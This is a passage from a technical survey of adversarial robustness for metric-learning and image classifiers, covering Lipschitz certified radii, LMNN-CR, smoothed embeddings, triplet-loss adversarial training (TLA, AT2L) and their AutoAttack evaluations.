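Reaching this ceiling requires an image exactly at its own class's stored vector, with the wrong class on the opposite side of the sphere. Ten classes can't all be opposite one another. Spread evenly, with the cosine of $-1/9$ given earlier, any two are $\sqrt{2+2/9}\approx1.49$ apart. The gap cannot exceed the distance between the two stored vectors, so

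$$r\le\frac{1.49}{2L}\approx\frac{0.745}{L}$$

Adding classes hardly lowers this figure if the embedding has enough dimensions. It is $0.711/L$ for a hundred classes and approaches $0.707/L$ as the number of classes grows.

The same condition applies to classifiers with a normalised softmax. On the sphere the largest cosine means the smallest distance, so such a classifier is a nearest-neighbour rule with one stored vector per class. The margins of the face-recognition losses can therefore be converted into certified radii. If an image meets the CosFace margin of 0.35 with ten evenly spread classes, its embedding is at least $0.35/1.49\approx0.235$ from the boundary, which certifies a radius of $0.235/L$. Perfect separation would roughly triple that radius. The FaceNet margin of 0.2 on squared distance certifies a much smaller one. Since $d_-^2-d_+^2=(d_--d_+)(d_-+d_+)$ and the sum $d_-+d_+$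 is at most 4, the gap in distance may be as small as about 0.05, which certifies a radius of only $0.025/L$.

So a metric-learning loss can raise the radius only until it has spread the classes evenly and gathered each one tightly. After that, only a smaller $L$ helps. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 in every colour value has Euclidean length $\tfrac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$, so a perfectly separated network would need $L\le0.43$ to certify the whole budget through Euclidean distances. If perturbations are measured in the maximum norm instead, $L$ could be as large as 23.8. Both conditions require that no perturbation within the budget moves the embedding by more than 0.745, about half the distance between two classes.

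Normalising can itself increase $L$. If a small perturbation moves the unnormalised embedding $z$ by $\Delta z$ at right angles to $z$, the normalised embedding moves by about

$$\frac{\|\Delta z\|}{\|z\|}$$

Halving the length of an embedding doubles the sensitivity of its direction to small changes in the embedding. NormFace and CosFace depend only on directions, so nothing in those losses keeps the embeddings long. *LipSim* (2023), a network that measures how similar two images look, lengthens its embeddings by adding a constant vector to each one. Its layers have Lipschitz constant 1, and to keep that constant after normalisation, the embeddings must have length at least 1 beforehand. But adding the same long vector to all embeddings also makes their directions more alike.

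### An exact margin for linear distances

For LMNN's linear map $z=Ax$, a formula gives the input margin exactly, so we don't need to bound it through $L$. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2020) derive this formula for a triplet in *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning* and add it to the LMNN loss. They call the result LMNN with certified robustness (LMNN-CR).

Take an anchor $x_a$, a target neighbour $x_p$ and an example $x_n$ of another class, and write $D$ for the squared learned distance and $M=A^\top A$, as before. Perturbing the anchor by $\delta$ changes the difference between its two squared distances by an amount linear in $\delta$:

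$$D(x_a+\delta,x_n)-D(x_a+\delta,x_p)=D(x_a,x_n)-D(x_a,x_p)-2\,\delta^\top M(x_n-x_p)$$

The quadratic terms cancel. The attacker wants to bring the left side to zero with the shortest possible $\delta$, and the best direction is that of $M(x_n-x_p)$. The length needed is

$$r_{apn}=\frac{D(x_a,x_n)-D(x_a,x_p)}{2\,\|M(x_n-x_p)\|}$$

The numerator is the quantity that LMNN pushes above 1. The denominator measures how strongly the distance responds to a perturbation in the attacker's best direction, and LMNN doesn't constrain it. Multiplying $M$ by a constant scales both equally, so the radius stays the same. In the two-coordinate example above, the radius is 0.75 for Euclidean distance and 0.05 for the matrix that scores better under LMNN.

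The added loss is a hinge on this radius. A triplet in the right order adds $[\tau^2-r_{apn}^2]_+$, where $\tau$ is the user's target radius, so triplets with a radius of at least $\tau$ contribute nothing. A triplet in the wrong order adds a constant $\tau^2$, which has no gradient, so the ordinary LMNN push term has to correct the order. The total is the LMNN loss plus $\lambda$ times the average of these penalties. Because the radius is a ratio, the new term is not convex in $M$, and LMNN's guarantee that every local minimum is global no longer holds.

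Yang and colleagues tested LMNN-CR on 2,000 training and 2,000 test digits from MNIST and on Isolet, a set of 7,797 recordings of spoken letters. They first reduced the dimension of both datasets with principal component analysis. This step is also linear, so the formula still gives the margin in the original space. The noise in the table is Gaussian, with average length 0.294 on MNIST and 0.423 on Isolet.

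| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LMNN | 90.6% | 88.4% | 0.153 |
| MNIST, LMNN-CR | 91.2% | 90.8% | 0.223 |
| Isolet, LMNN | 90.1% | 86.0% | 0.110 |
| Isolet, LMNN-CR | 91.1% | 87.9% | 0.125 |

The average radius grew by 46% on MNIST and 14% on Isolet, with little or no extra training time. Some of this gain is possible without the new term. Yang and colleagues also tried a variant of LMNN that has no term for the input margin and replaces the pull term with a penalty favouring low-rank matrices. It reached an average radius of 0.222 on MNIST and 0.151 on Isolet.

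They also ran no adversarial attack. Random noise is a much weaker test, as the table shows. On MNIST, accuracy dropped by only 2.2 points even though the noise was nearly twice as long as LMNN's average radius. Many images can also have a radius close to zero even when the average is well above it.

In *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, which provides the missing test, Wang and colleagues use the same formula but drop the LMNN objective and train the matrix to enlarge the radius directly. To certify a single-neighbour classifier, they find, for each wrong-class training example, the right-class example that gives the largest radius against it, then take the smallest of these radii. On MNIST, their distance had an error of 2.4% without an attack, 8.9% under perturbations of length 0.5 and 22.2% at length 1. At length 1, LMNN had an error of 99.9% and Euclidean distance, which needs no training,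 had 27.4%, so the improvement over Euclidean distance is modest. Because they compute the smallest successful perturbation exactly in the single-neighbour case, no stronger attack could change these figures.

When eleven neighbours vote, the results give only a range for the error under attack. For perturbations of length 1, LMNN's error lies between 33.6%, which an actual attack produced, and 100%, the upper limit from its certificate. The range for Euclidean distance is 10.4% to 36.0%. At length 2, the attack alone raised the error to 97.2% for LMNN and 20.4% for Euclidean distance.

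### Approximations for deep networks

No such formula exists for a deep network, and computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for a network with two layers. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, responded by treating the network as linear around each training image. If $f_y$ and $f_l$ are the scores of the right class and of a wrong one, the approximate input margin is

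$$\tilde r=\frac{f_y(x)-f_l(x)}{\|\nabla_x f_y(x)-\nabla_x f_l(x)\|_q}$$

The norm in the denominator is Euclidean when the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the sum of absolute values when the limit is on the largest change to any colour value. The hinge loss penalises $\tilde r$ when it falls below a chosen margin, and was applied to hidden layers as well as to the input.

The approximation $\tilde r$ can be large even when an adversarial example lies close by, because a network may be flat at a training image and steep a short distance away. To save computation, Elsayed and colleagues also treated the denominator as a constant when updating the weights, so training increased the difference between the scores without directly reducing the gradients. They reported 44% accuracy on ImageNet under FGSM, compared with 33% for cross-entropy, but their method took about 1.6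 times as much computation to train. Their strongest attack was an iterated version of FGSM, and AutoAttack did not yet exist, so these gains are not evidence of a large input margin.

Averaging over noise gives a genuine bound. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, take any network with unit-length embeddings and replace each embedding by its average over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on the input. They prove that the averaged embedding has Lipschitz constant

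$$L=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi\sigma^2}}\approx\frac{0.80}{\sigma}$$

however steep the original network is. They certify a radius of $\gamma/L$, with the average embedding of each class as its stored vector. One correction is necessary. Their printed formula for $\gamma$ divides by the squared distance between the two stored vectors instead of the distance, which would overstate the radius whenever the vectors are less than 1 apart.

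The ceiling for ten evenly spread classes becomes $0.745/L\approx0.93\,\sigma$. Certifying the CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 through its Euclidean length of 1.74 would therefore require noise with a standard deviation of about 1.9, on colour values that range from 0 to 1. No classifier could recognise much in such images. Smoothing is practical for smaller perturbations, but a computer can only estimate the average from samples, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. Sampling also takes time. On one graphics processor, Pautov and colleagues needed 0.044 seconds per image with 1,000 samples and 4.7 seconds with 100,000.

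### Lipschitz-trained prototype classifiers

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, make the most direct attempt to give a deep embedding both a gap and a small $L$. They combine a convolutional network with a prototype classifier, which stores one learned example per class and chooses the class of the nearest one. If the classifier compared images with prototypes pixel by pixel, $L$ would be 1 and the half-gap would already be a certified radius. But distances between raw pixels classify photographs poorly, and a deep embedding that fixes this can stretch small perturbations without limit.

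Training has two stages. In the first, the network learns with an ordinary linear layer and cross-entropy, plus a penalty on stretching. For each training image $x_i$, the method draws a noisy copy $y_i$ and adds

$$\big[\|z(x_i)-z(y_i)\|^2-L^2\|x_i-y_i\|^2\big]_+$$

with weight $\lambda=10$ and a target of $L=0.032$. The second stage freezes the network and fits one prototype per class. The prototypes are themselves images, so a person can look at them, and the network embeds them like any other input. The extra cost is one forward pass per batch, much less than the repeated gradient steps of adversarial training.

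The network does not meet its target, which would have given every correctly classified image a certified radius of half the gap divided by 0.032. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% of those on CIFAR-10 still violated the limit, and Khan and colleagues state that they have no certificate. Random noise is also a weak test of $L$. Their CIFAR-10 network maps 3,072 inputs to 64 outputs, and a linear map of that shape stretches its worst direction at least $\sqrt{3072/64}\approx6.9$ times as much as a typical random one. They measured an average stretch of 0.081 on random noise, so if the network is roughly linear over such distances, its true constant is at least 0.56, more than seventeen times the target. On MNIST, where the average stretch of 0.028 was within the target, the same reasoning gives a constant of about 0.2.

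A stronger penalty brings the network closer to the target but lowers its accuracy. With $\lambda=100$, violations on CIFAR-10 fell to 40%, but clean accuracy dropped from 78.1% at $\lambda=1$ to 67.0%. On Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 30.7%.

Because the embeddings are not normalised, the network can also meet any target by shrinking them all, which shrinks the gap too. Khan and colleagues note this effect and found that a target of zero produced almost the same training curves as 0.032. If the embeddings were restricted to the unit sphere, the network could not do this, and a smaller constant with the same gap would be a real gain.

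Measured robustness varies with the difficulty of the images. The table compares the prototype classifier with and without the Lipschitz penalty. The last column gives the average length of the perturbations found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the predicted label.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without penalty | Clean accuracy with penalty | Perturbation length, without and with |
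|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 98.1% | 1.57 and 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 76.5% | 0.194 and 0.194 |
| Imagenette | 76.4% | 67.2% | 0.387 and 0.414 |

On MNIST the penalty nearly doubled the length of the perturbation the attacker needed. Under forty steps of PGD, with the change to each pixel value limited to 0.20, the classifier kept about 53% accuracy, while every network trained without the penalty fell to almost zero. On CIFAR-10 the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points and did not lengthen the perturbation the attacker needed. That perturbation had an average length of 0.194, about one-ninth the length of one that changes every pixel value by the full 8/255 allowed. The difference on Imagenette was within the variation between runs.

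Khan and colleagues did not run AutoAttack, and their PGD attack used a single random start, so even the MNIST accuracy is only an upper bound. They also report that in early experiments their attack mistakenly maximised the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty, which plays no part in the prediction. This misdirected the attack and made the classifier look much more robust than it was.

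## A triplet loss with the attacked image as anchor

A penalty on random noise gives little control over the worst direction, which is the one an attacker uses. Adversarial training already searches for that direction, and a triplet loss can use the attacked images it produces. In Triplet Loss Adversarial training (TLA), Mao and colleagues attack an image and then require its embedding to be closer to that of a clean image of its own class than to that of the nearest clean image of another class. The loss therefore constrains how the embedding responds to perturbations, at least for those the training attack finds.

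Mao and colleagues describe TLA as the first use of metric learning to make deep networks robust to attack. This claim is slightly too strong, since *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training* (2019), which appeared in May of the same year, also combines adversarial training with a triplet loss.

### The loss

Let $x_a'$ be an attacked image of class $y$, $x_p$ a clean image of the same class and $x_n$ a clean image of another class, with embeddings $z_a'$, $z_p$ and $z_n$. The loss for one triplet is

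$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f(x_a')_y+\lambda_1\big[D(z_a',z_p)-D(z_a',z_n)+\alpha\big]_++\lambda_2\big(\|z_a'\|+\|z_p\|+\|z_n\|\big)$$

and the distance $D$ depends only on the angle between two embeddings:

$$D(u,v)=1-\frac{|u\cdot v|}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The first term is the usual adversarial training loss, cross-entropy on the attacked image. The clean images have no cross-entropy term and appear only in the other two terms.

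The second term is the FaceNet hinge with a rescaled distance. When the cosine is positive, $D$ is half the squared distance between the normalised embeddings. Because of the absolute value in the formula, two embeddings pointing in opposite directions count as identical, which is the reverse of what a metric-learning loss should do. This does not affect the MNIST network, which sets negative values to zero just before the embedding, so no cosine can be negative.

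Mao and colleagues used a very small margin $\alpha$ of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, 0.05 on MNIST and 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 0.1 in the same units for FaceNet. If an attacked image is 60 degrees from its positive, a margin of 0.03 requires the negative to be only 62 degrees away. On clean images, a margin this small would certify a radius of only about $0.01/L$. In TLA, however, the hinge loss is applied to the gap that remains after the attack, so the margin doesn't also have to allow for the perturbation.

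The third term penalises long embeddings. This discourages the network from lowering the cross-entropy by lengthening $z$ without changing any angle, but a perturbation can turn a shorter embedding more easily. Mao and colleagues set the term's weight $\lambda_2$ to 0.001 on all three datasets and did not test the loss without the term.

### One training step

On CIFAR-10, $\lambda_1$ was 2 and each batch held 50 images. A training step goes as follows:

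1. Draw a batch of images, and for each one a random clean image of the same class to serve as the positive.
2. Run PGD on the batch to raise the cross-entropy. The attack ignores the triplet term, which would make it slower.
3. Draw a further 500 clean images and compute their embeddings.
4. For each attacked image, take as the negative the image from this pool that has a different class and the smallest angular distance to it.
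5. Compute the three-part loss and update the weights.

Only one image in each triplet is attacked, because the attack takes the most computation. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, each anchor also has a second positive, which gives it two triplet terms with the same negative. Mao and colleagues add uniform random noise, within the attack budget, to the clean images. At test time, the network has the same layers as before and still predicts through its softmax.

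Mao and colleagues call their negatives semi-hard, but not in FaceNet's sense. TLA takes the closest negative in the pool even if it is closer than the positive, so it keeps the cases in which the attack has succeeded, which FaceNet's rule would skip. The cross-entropy term gives TLA some protection against the collapse that such negatives can cause, because collapse is a poor way to lower the total loss. If every image had the same embedding, the hinge would add only $2\times0.03=0.06$ per triplet, but the classifier could do no better than guess, and on ten balanced classes the cross-entropy would be at least $\log 10\approx 2.3$.

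The attack maximises the cross-entropy without the triplet term, so it does not necessarily find the perturbation that brings the embedding closest to a negative. Some perturbation within the budget could therefore reverse the order of the distances even if the hinge is zero on every training image. This matters less for a softmax classifier than for one that predicts from nearest neighbours.

### Why the attacked image is the anchor

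A triplet loss compares the anchor's distance to the positive with its distance to the negative, so only the anchor appears in both distances. When the attacked image is the anchor, the gradient pulls its embedding towards its own class and pushes it away from the wrong one. The nearest negative is also chosen by its distance from the attacked image's embedding, so it tends to come from the class that the attacker is approaching.

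In the opposite arrangement, a clean image is the anchor and the attacked image is the positive. The hinge can then pull the attacked image towards its class, but it has no term for the distance between the attacked image and the wrong class. The earlier example on the unit circle shows the difference. The attacked image is at 15 degrees, a clean image of its class at −30 and an image of another class at 50. With the attacked image as anchor and a margin of 0.03, the hinge is

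$$(1-\cos45°)-(1-\cos35°)+0.03\approx0.293-0.181+0.03\approx0.14$$

With the clean image as anchor, the distance to the attacked image is still 0.293, but the distance to the negative is $1-\cos80°\approx0.826$. The hinge is therefore zero and gives no gradient, even though the attacked image is closer to the wrong class than to its own.

### Results on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues used the wide residual network of Madry and colleagues, who introduced PGD training, and limited perturbations to 8/255. They ran PGD-20 from one random start and, in a separate test, with twenty restarts, where an image counts as correct only if it is classified correctly in all twenty runs. The table also gives accuracy under forty steps of an attack that adds momentum to each gradient step.

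| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-20, 20 restarts | Momentum attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.14% | 45.72% | 45.21% | 45.16% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.79% | 48.50% | 45.98% | 45.97% |
| TLA, random negative | 81.02% | 49.94% | 45.55% | 49.63% |
| TLA, clean image as anchor | 86.19% | 49.70% | 49.15% | 49.29% |
| TLA | 86.21% | 51.59% | 50.03% | 50.09% |

TLA's clean accuracy is 0.93 points lower than adversarial training's. Its robust accuracy is 5.87 points higher when the attack uses one start and 4.82 points higher when it uses twenty. Its lead over logit pairing grows with the extra starts, from 3.09 points to 4.05. Logit pairing's own lead over adversarial training therefore shrinks from 2.78 points to 0.77, so most of its apparent benefit disappears under the stronger attack.

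The network was also more robust to kinds of attack it had not been trained on. Mao and colleagues report the largest gain, 13.1 points, under DeepFool, an attack that looks for a short path to the nearest decision boundary, but this is weak evidence because they ran it for only two steps. Under ten steps of PGD with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation, accuracy was 41.1% for TLA, 38.6% for logit pairing and 36.8% for adversarial training.

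### Which parts of the method matter

The choice of anchor seems to matter a little. Using a clean image as the anchor instead of the attacked one lowered accuracy under attack with restarts by 0.88 points and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

The evidence on negatives is less clear, because the momentum attack and PGD with restarts differ by more than four points for random negatives, though they agree to within 0.2 points in every other row of the table. Under PGD with restarts, the version with random negatives is barely better than adversarial training, which suggests that the search for near negatives produces nearly all the gain. If the momentum result is more representative, random negatives account for 4.47 points of TLA's 4.93-point advantage over adversarial training, and the search adds less than half a point of adversarial accuracy. Near negatives also improve clean accuracy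 by more than five points.

Mao and colleagues also varied how many candidates the search covers. One candidate is the same as a random negative.

| Candidate negatives | Seconds per iteration | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 81.02% | 49.94% |
| 250 | 2.26 | 86.38% | 50.71% |
| 500 | 2.69 | 88.32% | 50.46% |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 86.71% | 51.22% |
| 2,000 | 5.99 | 87.45% | 50.20% |

They conclude that robustness peaks between 500 and 1,000 candidates and that very hard negatives hurt, but the differences are too small to support this. The main CIFAR-10 model and one run in this table both used 500 candidates, yet they scored 51.59% and 50.46% under PGD-20 and differed by 2.11 points in clean accuracy. Unless some other setting changed, repeating the training can shift the result by more than varying the pool from 250 to 2,000 candidates does. A pool of 250 gave most of the improvement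 in clean accuracy and made each iteration 25% longer, so there is little reason to use a larger pool.

The remaining ablations use MNIST, with a budget of 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1 and a hundred-step PGD attack. Mao and colleagues trained their MNIST model five times, and the results varied little. Changing the margin had almost no effect. Accuracy was 96.60% with a margin of zero, 96.72% with the best margin (0.05) and 96.35% with the largest (0.2). The margin is central to the loss in LMNN and FaceNet, but here most of the benefit seems to come from requiring each attacked image to be closer to its positive than to its negative.

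The weight of the triplet term matters little either, once it is above zero. Without the term, accuracy was 94.82%. A weight of 0.025 raised it to 96.31%, and the best weight, 0.5, raised it to 96.96%. Surprisingly, a twentieth of the best weight gives more than two-thirds of the gain. The zero-weight figure comes from the adversarial training baseline, whose loss also lacks the norm penalty and clean images, so some of the gain may come from adding those rather than the triplets.

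The hinge worked best on the last embedding, at 96.72%, compared with 96.14% on a lower layer, 96.48% on a middle layer and 96.34% on the class scores.

### Smaller gains on other networks and datasets

The improvement is smaller on a convolutional network without residual connections. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 34.83% accuracy under PGD-20 with adversarial training, 35.32% with logit pairing and 35.38% with TLA. TLA's lead over logit pairing is 0.06 points, or six images out of 10,000.

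Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. Under PGD-20 with twenty restarts, a ResNet-50 scored 19.25% after adversarial training, 19.76% with logit pairing and 20.47% with TLA. Clean accuracy was 44.77%, 41.53% and 40.89% respectively. TLA therefore scored 1.22 points higher than adversarial training under attack and 3.88 points lower on clean images. The comparison also favours TLA, because Mao and colleagues started its training from the finished adversarially trained network.

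The number of classes may explain part of the difference. A batch held only 20 images and the pool of negatives held 50, so the pool lacked most of each anchor's 199 wrong classes. The nearest image in the pool will often belong to a class that the attack is not approaching.

On MNIST, TLA reached 96.79% accuracy under a hundred steps of PGD with twenty restarts, compared with 94.93% for logit pairing and 93.87% for adversarial training. Clean accuracy was also higher with TLA than with adversarial training, at 99.52% compared with 99.24%.

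### Where the embeddings end up

Mao and colleagues checked whether the loss rearranges the embeddings as intended. For each class $k$, they took the average angular distance between the clean images of $k$ and the attacked images wrongly assigned to $k$, and divided it by the average distance between two clean images of $k$. The separation ratio $r$ is the average of this quotient over all classes. A ratio of 1 means that the misclassified images are as close to the clean images of the class as those are to one another, so a higher ratio is better.

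A second ratio, $r'$, divides the average distance between attacked images and clean images of their true class by the average distance within that class, so a lower value is better. Mao and colleagues also classified each embedding by a vote among its 50 nearest neighbours. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, with both ratios measured at 8/255.

| Training method | Neighbour vote, clean | Neighbour vote, attacked | $r$ (wrong class) | $r'$ (true class) |
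|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.06% | 47.46% | 1.053 | 1.342 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 89.63% | 48.85% | 1.038 | 2.313 |
| TLA | 86.29% | 51.74% | 1.093 | 1.191 |

TLA brings attacked images closer to their own class. In an undefended network $r'$ is 3.604. Adversarial training reduces it to 1.342, and TLA cuts the remaining excess over 1 by a little under half. TLA pushes attacked images away from the wrong class much less. When an attack succeeds against TLA, the embedding is only 9% farther from the wrong class than that class's own members are from one another. Mao and colleagues' two-dimensional projections show such images at the edge of the wrong class, but the measured separation at this budget is slight.

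Neither ratio reliably predicts robustness. On MNIST at the full budget, $r'$ is slightly worse for TLA than for adversarial training (1.072 against 1.042), although TLA is about three points more accurate under attack. On Tiny ImageNet, $r$ is just below 1 for all three methods, and adversarial training has the highest value. Also, $r$ covers only successful attacks, so its value for each network comes from a different set of images.

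Under PGD-20, the neighbour vote has nearly the same accuracy as TLA's softmax, 51.74% against 51.59%. This suggests that an attack that fools the classifier has usually moved the embedding among images of the wrong class, and that the linear layer is not the weak point. However, the attack targeted the softmax, and one that targeted the neighbours would probably lower the vote's accuracy further.

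Better separation should also make successful attacks easier to detect. Mao and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to each class and rejected images that had low density under all of them. On CIFAR-10, TLA improved the detector's area under the curve, which measures how well it ranks attacked images below clean ones, by up to 6.45 points over the other methods. The attacks used perturbations of 25/255, three times the usual budget, and targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to fool both.

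### TLA under AutoAttack

The attacks in the original evaluation mostly follow the gradient of the cross-entropy, as the training attack does, so TLA could have learned to resist that particular search. There was some evidence in 2019 that TLA does not mask its gradients. A network with badly masked gradients often does worse on images made to fool another network than on attacks that use its own gradients, but TLA's CIFAR-10 accuracy on such transferred images was 70.63%, far above its accuracy under PGD.

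A year later, Croce and Hein (2020) ran a better test in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They obtained the CIFAR-10 network from its authors and ran AutoAttack on it. They also tested the public adversarially trained network of Madry and colleagues, which has the same architecture. AutoAttack includes the targeted version of APGD-DLR, which tries to reach each of the nine wrong classes in turn.

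| Attack | Adversarial training | TLA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 44.75% | 49.65% | 4.90 |
| APGD-DLR, untargeted | 46.03% | 50.33% | 4.30 |
| APGD-DLR, targeted | 44.28% | 47.44% | 3.16 |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 47.91% | 3.16 |
| Square | 53.10% | 56.98% | 3.88 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 44.04% | 47.41% | 3.37 |

TLA's accuracy fell 2.62 points from the 50.03% that Mao and colleagues had reported. That was a small drop for the time, as 13 of the 49 deterministic networks that Croce and Hein tested lost more than ten points. Its lead over adversarial training shrank from 4.82 points to 3.37, about 70% of its original size.

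The results show no sign of gradient masking. Square, which uses no gradients, was the weakest of the attacks, and the other three parts of AutoAttack together broke only three images that targeted APGD-DLR had missed. The change of loss doesn't explain the drop in TLA's accuracy either, because untargeted APGD-DLR broke slightly fewer images than the search on cross-entropy. The extra adversarial examples came from targeting every wrong class separately, which lowered TLA's accuracy by 2.89 points and the adversarially trained network's by 1.75. TLA's training attack is untargeted and its hinge loss uses only the nearest negative, which may leave the more distant classes less well defended.

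A lead of 3.37 points is large for this field, but it comes from only one network of each kind. If training runs vary as much as those of Ye and colleagues' wider network, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points.

The training schedule is another possible explanation. The baseline of Mao and colleagues has the same clean accuracy, 87.14%, as the public network of Madry and colleagues, which suggests that they evaluated that network instead of training their own. They stopped training TLA 5,000 iterations after lowering the learning rate, and adversarially trained networks are often most robust soon after such a reduction. In Croce and Hein's evaluation, a network that Rice, Wong and Kolter produced by stopping ordinary adversarial training early reached 53.42%, six points above TLA, but that network is twice as wide. The logit pairing result counts against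 this explanation, because Mao and colleagues trained that network themselves with the same general settings and it reached only 45.98% with restarts. The decisive control would be the same network trained on the same schedule with the triplet weight set to zero, evaluated with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein did not test logit pairing, so there is no AutoAttack figure to support TLA's four-point lead over that method.

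### How close TLA is to LMNN

Nobody seems to have published a regulariser for deep classifiers under the name LMNN. Yang and colleagues' LMNN-CR builds directly on LMNN, but only for linear distances. TLA is the nearest equivalent for a softmax classifier, and Mao and colleagues cite Weinberger and Saul among their sources for metric learning.

LMNN and TLA use the same hinge, but LMNN lets a class consist of several separate clumps, whereas TLA draws its positive at random from the whole class. If a class had two clumps with another class in between, many TLA triplets would violate the margin, and training would push the clumps towards each other. This suits a linear layer with one weight vector per class better than it would a nearest-neighbour rule.

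LMNN also penalises every impostor, whereas TLA penalises only the closest one in its pool. A perturbation that moves an image towards the second-closest class therefore does not increase the hinge loss, although cross-entropy still covers all the classes.

Later work has developed both the theory and the loss. *Rethinking Clustering for Robustness* (2020) cites TLA's regulariser and links theoretical guarantees of robustness to the magnet loss, which compares an embedding with clusters instead of single images. Its classifier assigns an image to the class of the nearest cluster, so the condition on the gap and the Lipschitz constant applies to it directly, whereas TLA's softmax has no such guarantee. *Enhancing Robust Representation in Adversarial Training* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) keeps TLA's two aims, which it calls alignment and exclusion, but uses the predicted probabilities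 to decide how to push classes apart. To pull each class together, it weights the features by the linear layer's parameters.

### Images whose true class has changed

All the attacks so far assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class. If someone erases part of a handwritten 8 so that it becomes a 3, and the classifier still predicts 8, the classifier is also wrong. This is an invariance attack, which stays within a perturbation budget and changes the class a person would assign but not the prediction. The usual attacks, which change the prediction but not the true class, are called sensitivity attacks.

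Adversarial training teaches a network to give the same answer for every perturbation within the allowed budget, which is a mistake wherever the perturbation changes the true class. Defending against perturbations that fool the network can therefore weaken its defence against those that change the true class. TLA reinforces this training by pulling attacked images towards their original class.

Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, address both kinds with two triplet terms:

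$$\mathcal{L}=-\log f(x_a)_y+\lambda_1\,\ell(z_a,z_p',z_n)+\lambda_2\,\ell(z_a,z_p'',z_n)+\lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$$

Here $\ell$ is TLA's angular hinge, $z_p'$ is the embedding of an image from a sensitivity attack, and $z_p''$ is the embedding of an image from an invariance attack. The last term again penalises long embeddings. The anchor $x_a$ is a clean image, the arrangement that did slightly worse in TLA's ablation. Ovalle and colleagues describe the approach as a form of optimal transport, but the loss does not involve a transport problem.

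The second hinge makes sense only if the altered image belongs to the anchor's class. For example, an 8 that has been turned into a 3 would be paired with a clean 3. Pairing it with the original 8 would teach the network the error that the attack exploits. The paper does not specify how it forms the pairs.

The experiments use MNIST, and the figures are averages over three runs.

| Training method | Clean | Sensitivity attack (FGSM) | Invariance attack |
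|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With the sensitivity triplet | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
| With both triplets | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

The sensitivity triplet alone lowered accuracy on invariance attacks by 3.18 points, as expected from the conflict between the two goals. Adding the invariance triplet raised accuracy to 2.13 points above the baseline.

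The test for sensitivity is too weak to show that the network resists both kinds of attack. Ovalle and colleagues made one FGSM image for each digit and ran no attack with more than one step. For all three networks, accuracy under FGSM was within about 0.2 percentage points of clean accuracy, so the test could hardly have detected a difference between them. Networks trained on one-step attacks can also fail completely against PGD while scoring well under FGSM.

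## Two other triplet designs and how they were tested

TLA kept about 70% of its advantage over adversarial training when Croce and Hein attacked it with AutoAttack. Two other triplet methods from 2019, AT2L and MTER, had larger reported gains, but against much weaker attacks. Like TLA, both use the attacked image as the anchor, but they use its clean original as the positive. AT2L measures distance at a different layer than TLA does, and MTER changes the training attack's objective.

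### AT2L: a triplet on the class scores

Li, Yi and colleagues introduced AT2L, short for adversarial training with triplet loss, in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Training*. Let $x$ be a clean image, $x'$ its attacked copy and $x_n$ an image from the class that the network wrongly assigns to $x'$. The added term is

$$\big[\|h(x')-h(x)\|_\infty-\|h(x')-h(x_n)\|_\infty+\alpha\big]_+$$

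where $h$ is the output of the last fully connected layer. In a classifier this is the vector of class scores, so AT2L measures distance one layer after the embedding. The maximum norm reduces the distance to the largest difference in any single score.

Suppose there are three classes, and the scores are $(6,1,0)$ for the clean image, $(2,3,0)$ for its attacked copy and $(0,6,1)$ for an image of the wrong class. The attacked copy is at distance 4 from its original and 3 from the other image, so with $\alpha=1$ the loss is 2. To lower it, training raises the attacked image's score for the true class and lowers its score for the wrong one. Cross-entropy on the attacked image already does this, so a triplet loss on the scores probably adds less than one on the embedding. The scores also have no fixed scale, so once the attacked copy is closer to its original than to the other image, the network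 can meet any margin by scaling up the scores.

AT2L adds the triplet term to cross-entropy on both clean and attacked images. It attacks the whole training set, retrains the network on clean and attacked images until convergence, and repeats the cycle, whereas standard adversarial training attacks the current weights for every batch. For most of each round, AT2L therefore trains the network on images that fooled an earlier version of it. The main experiments use an ensemble version, which collects attacked images from several attacks and several networks and draws $x_n$ from any other class.

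### Training on one attack and testing with another

Li and colleagues compared AT2L with the same procedure without the triplet term. They trained some networks on gradient attacks, namely FGSM, a variant of it that pushes an image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, and ten-step versions of both. They trained others on the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack or on a mixture. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 after ten rounds, first without the triplet term and then with it.

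| Attacks used in training | Error under FGSM | Error under C&W |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attacks | 50.3% and 41.8% | 98.8% and 97.9% |
| C&W | 81.9% and 62.8% | 43.0% and 35.7% |
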